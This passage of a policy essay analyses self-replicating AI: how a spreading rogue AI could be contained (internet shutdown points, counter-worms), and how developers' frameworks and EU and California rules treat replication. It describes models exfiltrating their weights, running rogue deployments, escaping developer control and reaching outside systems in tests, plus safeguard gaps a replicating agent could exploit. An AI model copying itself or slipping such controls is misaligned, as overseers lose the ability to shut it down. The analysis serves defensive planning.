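Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but there is no single off switch. One approach is for the largest backbone networks to stop sending other networks the routing information needed to reach them. That would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of those networks are probably outside the United States. Another is to attack the system that translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. But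 many other computers keep local copies, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need web addresses.

The physical approach is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than a thousand such buildings and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, but disabling the 10 to 20 largest buildings and the right groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Private connections and satellites would still carry some traffic.

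Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove the copies without the internet, while the shutdown disrupted banks, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. The Morris worm caused the same difficulty on a small scale in 1988.

The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs, and hunter programs that would find the AI and delete it. In 2024, Greenblatt similarly suggested that a full defence might involve releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents to take the resources first, possibly by committing crimes. He listed this among the "really crazy things" that organisations would be unwilling to do.

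In August 2003, someone released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including those of the US Navy and the State Department. The police who deleted Emotet had better results because they already controlled the servers that sent commands to infected machines. If a replicating AI had no such servers, defenders would need something closer to Welchia, a second replicating program that broke into strangers' computers and that they might also fail to control.

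Any of these measures would also require a government to know what it was facing. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. A government might retaliate against an uninvolved country if it mistook a rogue AI for a foreign army, or ask the attacking country for help if it mistook a foreign army for a rogue AI.

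Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should plan together beforehand and put most of their effort into prevention. A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covers that planning. Both works concern much worse events than a botnet of TV boxes, but they imply that nobody should put off ordinary defences against early replicators in the belief that governments have something stronger in reserve.

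### Preparing for replicators that stay

In October 2026, Anthropic advised making systems harder for replicating AI to spread through and said to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). This amounts to limiting the number of copies rather than relying on removing them all. The history of botnets suggests that this is sensible, but it is less reassuring if the AI can improve itself, because the copies that defenders tolerate this year may be more capable next year.

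MalwareTech argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks aren't particularly new and don't require AI. If so, the hard part is getting people to use them. Papernot told eNCA that security experts have been asking for better protection for decades, and that people still don't install patches in time. He also wants developers to report security incidents, because otherwise outside researchers have to work out what the threat is before they can start on a countermeasure.

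In the infection model, a worm on household devices died out only if owners cleaned them within about 4.3 days on average, whereas Conficker infections took about two years to halve. Owners of cheap TV boxes are unlikely to act faster, since many will never learn that anything is wrong, and some boxes may never get a fix.

Internet providers could quarantine infected connections within days, without waiting for the devices' owners to act. But a household that loses its connection because of an infected TV box may also lose its phone service and someone's ability to work from home. A provider will want to be fairly sure before disconnecting thousands of customers, and the worm can keep spreading while the provider checks.

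## How company frameworks and laws treat replication and misuse

Internet providers and hosting companies can act only after copies have begun to spread. Developers' own safety frameworks and, more recently, legislation apply earlier, when a developer decides whether to train or release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each started with a threshold for replication and later demoted or removed it.

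### From a threshold to one pathway among eight

Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy with ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it either could substantially help people cause a catastrophe or showed the beginnings of an ability to replicate by itself.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the replication trigger with a "checkpoint". Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model reaches it by doing a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint meant more testing and faster work on safeguards, but it did not automatically bring in ASL-3, as the replication trigger had. The policy mentioned replication only in brackets, as an example of something that might deserve similar attention.

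A critic commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic had not explained the change, but the policy's changelog does give a reason. Anthropic had picked the original trigger to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and it came to think that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" didn't call for ASL-3. The changelog doesn't give the evidence behind this change of mind. Its wording leaves room for a higher replication threshold, but Anthropic never set one. The February 2026 rewrite dropped replication from the thresholds altogether, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes.

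Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present form in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2. It has four thresholds:

- significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training
- the ability to stand in for the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets
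- AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams

The translation agent meets none of these thresholds. It doesn't help anyone build a weapon, it does no research, and as a rogue agent on a rented server it has no sensitive assets to compromise. But the list also has no threshold for hacking, which is a form of misuse, so it doesn't simply favour misuse over replication.

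Replication now appears in the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the August 2026 *Risk Report*, which describes eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. In one, a model copies its weights to outside computers and runs itself there, and in another, it sets up a rogue deployment on Anthropic's own machines. Anthropic treats these two as the likely routes to irreversible harm, though it expects to stop either before the harm occurs.

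In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that even a model that got its weights out, found computing power and kept running would have little potential for major harm compared with most of the other pathways. It added that catching the model in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. That view is reasonable for a model whose ability to stay hidden was at best near its limit, but it gets weaker as models get stronger. The report also counts part of the danger as misuse, since an escaped copy gives criminals another, probably less secure, place to steal the weights from, even if the copy can't support itself.

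Restoring the 2023 replication trigger would change little at Anthropic. Its strongest models have had ASL-3 protections since May 2025 because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons. A replication threshold would matter more if it required measures that ASL-3 doesn't include.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. The first version, from May 2024, had a capability level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, which describes the translation agent almost exactly. In February 2025 the company dropped that level and added levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, to undermine human control. The September 2025 version said more about models that interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

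Both companies shifted their focus from copies surviving outside their systems to models doing damage inside them, which is where Ngo thought the greater danger lay. This makes sense for a developer that keeps its best weights private, but less sense for the world as a whole, because the models that copied themselves in the 2026 experiments were open-weight models from other companies.

### OpenAI's five criteria

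OpenAI has been the most explicit about how it decides which risks to track. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included replication in a tracked category called model autonomy. The framework classified a model as Critical if it could survive and replicate profitably "in the wild", and OpenAI committed not to develop a Critical model further until safeguards reduced the risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a new list of Research Categories, which don't hold up a release. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on that list too, so OpenAI was not just ranking misuse above autonomy. The tracked categories are now biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that a capability has to meet all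 five of OpenAI's criteria for tracking. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* they are roughly as follows:

- plausible: someone can identify a route from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests exist, or could exist, that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm could mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new: nobody could have caused the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021
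- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right

A model that helps novices make a known biological weapon could cause severe harm, and we don't need a theory about AI to see this, because natural germs have killed millions of people. The risk counts as net new because that criterion considers who the attacker is, and state laboratories could make such weapons in 2021 but novices couldn't. An outbreak is hard to reverse, though vaccines can limit it. The risk meets the measurability criterion least clearly, since even Hong and colleagues' trial didn't establish whether the models helped or hindered novices.

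Replication is simple to test, because an evaluator can tell an agent to copy itself and count the copies. The count measures how well the agent copies, which may not track how much harm a population of copies would do. Whether replication is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. Worms were already causing billions of dollars of damage before 2021, but a population of agents that works out its own attacks and has no operator would have been impossible then.

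Autonomous replication fits the "irremediable" criterion well, given how long Conficker survived. It arguably fits better than hacking, which OpenAI tracks even though a victim with good backups can undo much of an attack. But the replicating AIs would also have to do severe harm. They would have to do about twenty times as much damage as NotPetya to reach $200 billion, and nobody has tested whether they could.

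So "net new" and "irremediable" don't explain the ranking. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name a criterion that replication fails, but it describes threat models and evaluations for the Research Categories as work in progress, which suggests that the problem lies with the other three criteria. For replication, OpenAI has to forecast nearly everything that happens after a model copies itself, whereas for biology it has to forecast only how much a model helps, because the rest follows from how pathogens are known to behave.

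The low ranking also comes partly from how OpenAI defines this research category. It covers systems that survive, replicate and do severe harm through crime without using abilities that OpenAI already tracks elsewhere, so an AI worm that breaks into computers belongs under cybersecurity. That leaves systems like the translation agent, and it is hard to see how one could do $200 billion of damage.

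Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is a doomed approach, and gave autonomous replication as an example. I think he would be right about a population that adapts, since nobody can specify its next move beforehand.

A company that tracked every danger it couldn't describe could not tell when its safeguards were good enough.

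The criteria may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. These steps followed a failure of control in which an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal hacking tests, though nobody had misused it.

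### The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Government advisers sort AI risks mainly by cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. An AI worm that keeps running after its author is arrested belongs under both.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assess four risks from the most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code lists self-replication among the things that could lead to loss of control and among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for risks. The AI Act's introductory recitals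 also mention models "making copies of themselves".

European rules therefore treat replication as one cause of loss of control, not as a separate risk. A developer that signs the Code must still consider replication, even if its own framework has no threshold for it. The Code's security rules also treat the model as a possible insider threat that might exfiltrate its own weights.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, doesn't mention self-replication. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. For the definition to apply, the model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack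 or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

California's definition covers a model that helps a person with a weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only when the model acts largely alone. It excludes the extortionist who uses a model to improve his own attack on the dental clinics, however much he steals, but could include a worm that keeps operating without him. For hacking, California uses human oversight to decide what counts, much as people do who think replication is different in kind.

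The translation agents' scams would count as theft without oversight, but the four hundred copies would have to steal $2.5 million each to reach $1 billion. Even then, thousands of small frauds might not count as a "single incident", so the law is better suited to a disaster than to harm that builds up slowly.

The definition of loss of control in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has two parts. One is the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which closely follows the EU's wording. The other is autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which closely follows California's. The definition doesn't mention self-replication.

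Both sets of rules also depend on how much computing went into training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from Canada to India, the total would be

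6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is a little over half the EU's threshold and about 6% of California's. By default, neither set of rules would cover this model, though the European Commission can designate smaller models. A size threshold works reasonably well for dangers that appear first in the largest models, such as help with new weapons, but badly for a danger that may come from many copies of a mediocre model.

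### Which safeguards work against which danger

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), links the risk of misuse to a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk of losing control of a model depends, in his account, on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. This division is less clear for replication, because an escaped or published model is no longer subject to its developer's safeguards.

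| Safeguard | Addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Mostly misuse | Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away |
| Screening users | Misuse, and agents that rely on a hosted model | A copy with its own weights has no account to check |
| Securing weights | Both | Does nothing about models that are already public |
| Monitoring by the developer | Both | Ends when the model runs on someone else's computers |
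| Limiting open release | Both | Nobody can recall weights after publication |
| Checks by compute providers | Both, but especially replication on rented machines | Hijacked computers have no rental customer |

None of the six works only against replication. Treating replication as its own kind of risk would mostly change how much effort each one deserves. Suppose 70% of the harm from misuse passes through hosted models, and filters on those models stop 90% of it. The filters would prevent 63% of all harm from misuse. If only 5% of the harm from replicating systems passes through hosted models, the same filters would prevent 4.5% of that harm. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company could have strong protection against misuse and very little against replication.

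How secure a model's weights need to be depends partly on whether the model can replicate. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main weapons threat came from many people using a model without safeguards, that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is sensible if each thief adds only the harm he does himself. But if the stolen model can replicate, one theft may be enough to cause widespread harm, so the small number of possible thieves is much less reassuring.

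Many of the controls would work against either a human thief or a model copying itself. Anthropic has described requiring several people to approve access to weights, and planting fake weights to detect anyone who accesses them. It also limits outbound internet traffic from its systems. If a company allowed only ten gigabytes a day to leave, a terabyte of weights would take a hundred days to copy out, but an eight-gigabyte model could be copied out on the first day.

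Misuse and autonomous replication require different monitoring. To catch misuse, Anthropic uses classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. But a model may start a copy of itself during a harmless task, with no suspicious request to detect, so the developer has to monitor what its agents do and how its chips are being used.

Limiting the open release of model weights would do the most to reduce both replication and misuse, but it would also be the most disruptive measure, because researchers and small companies depend on open-weight models. Neither the EU's Code nor SB 53 forbids publishing weights. Arguments for a limit have mainly concerned weapons and hacking, so a model that is weak at both could look safe to publish. Evidence that such a model could run a worm when given the right software, as Guan and colleagues' model did, would be a separate reason to hesitate.

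These rules put their duties on developers and largely leave out checks by compute providers, the safeguard that would gain most from treating replication separately. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify certain customers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill covered only customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, so the translator's agent, renting one server at a time, would have gone unnoticed.
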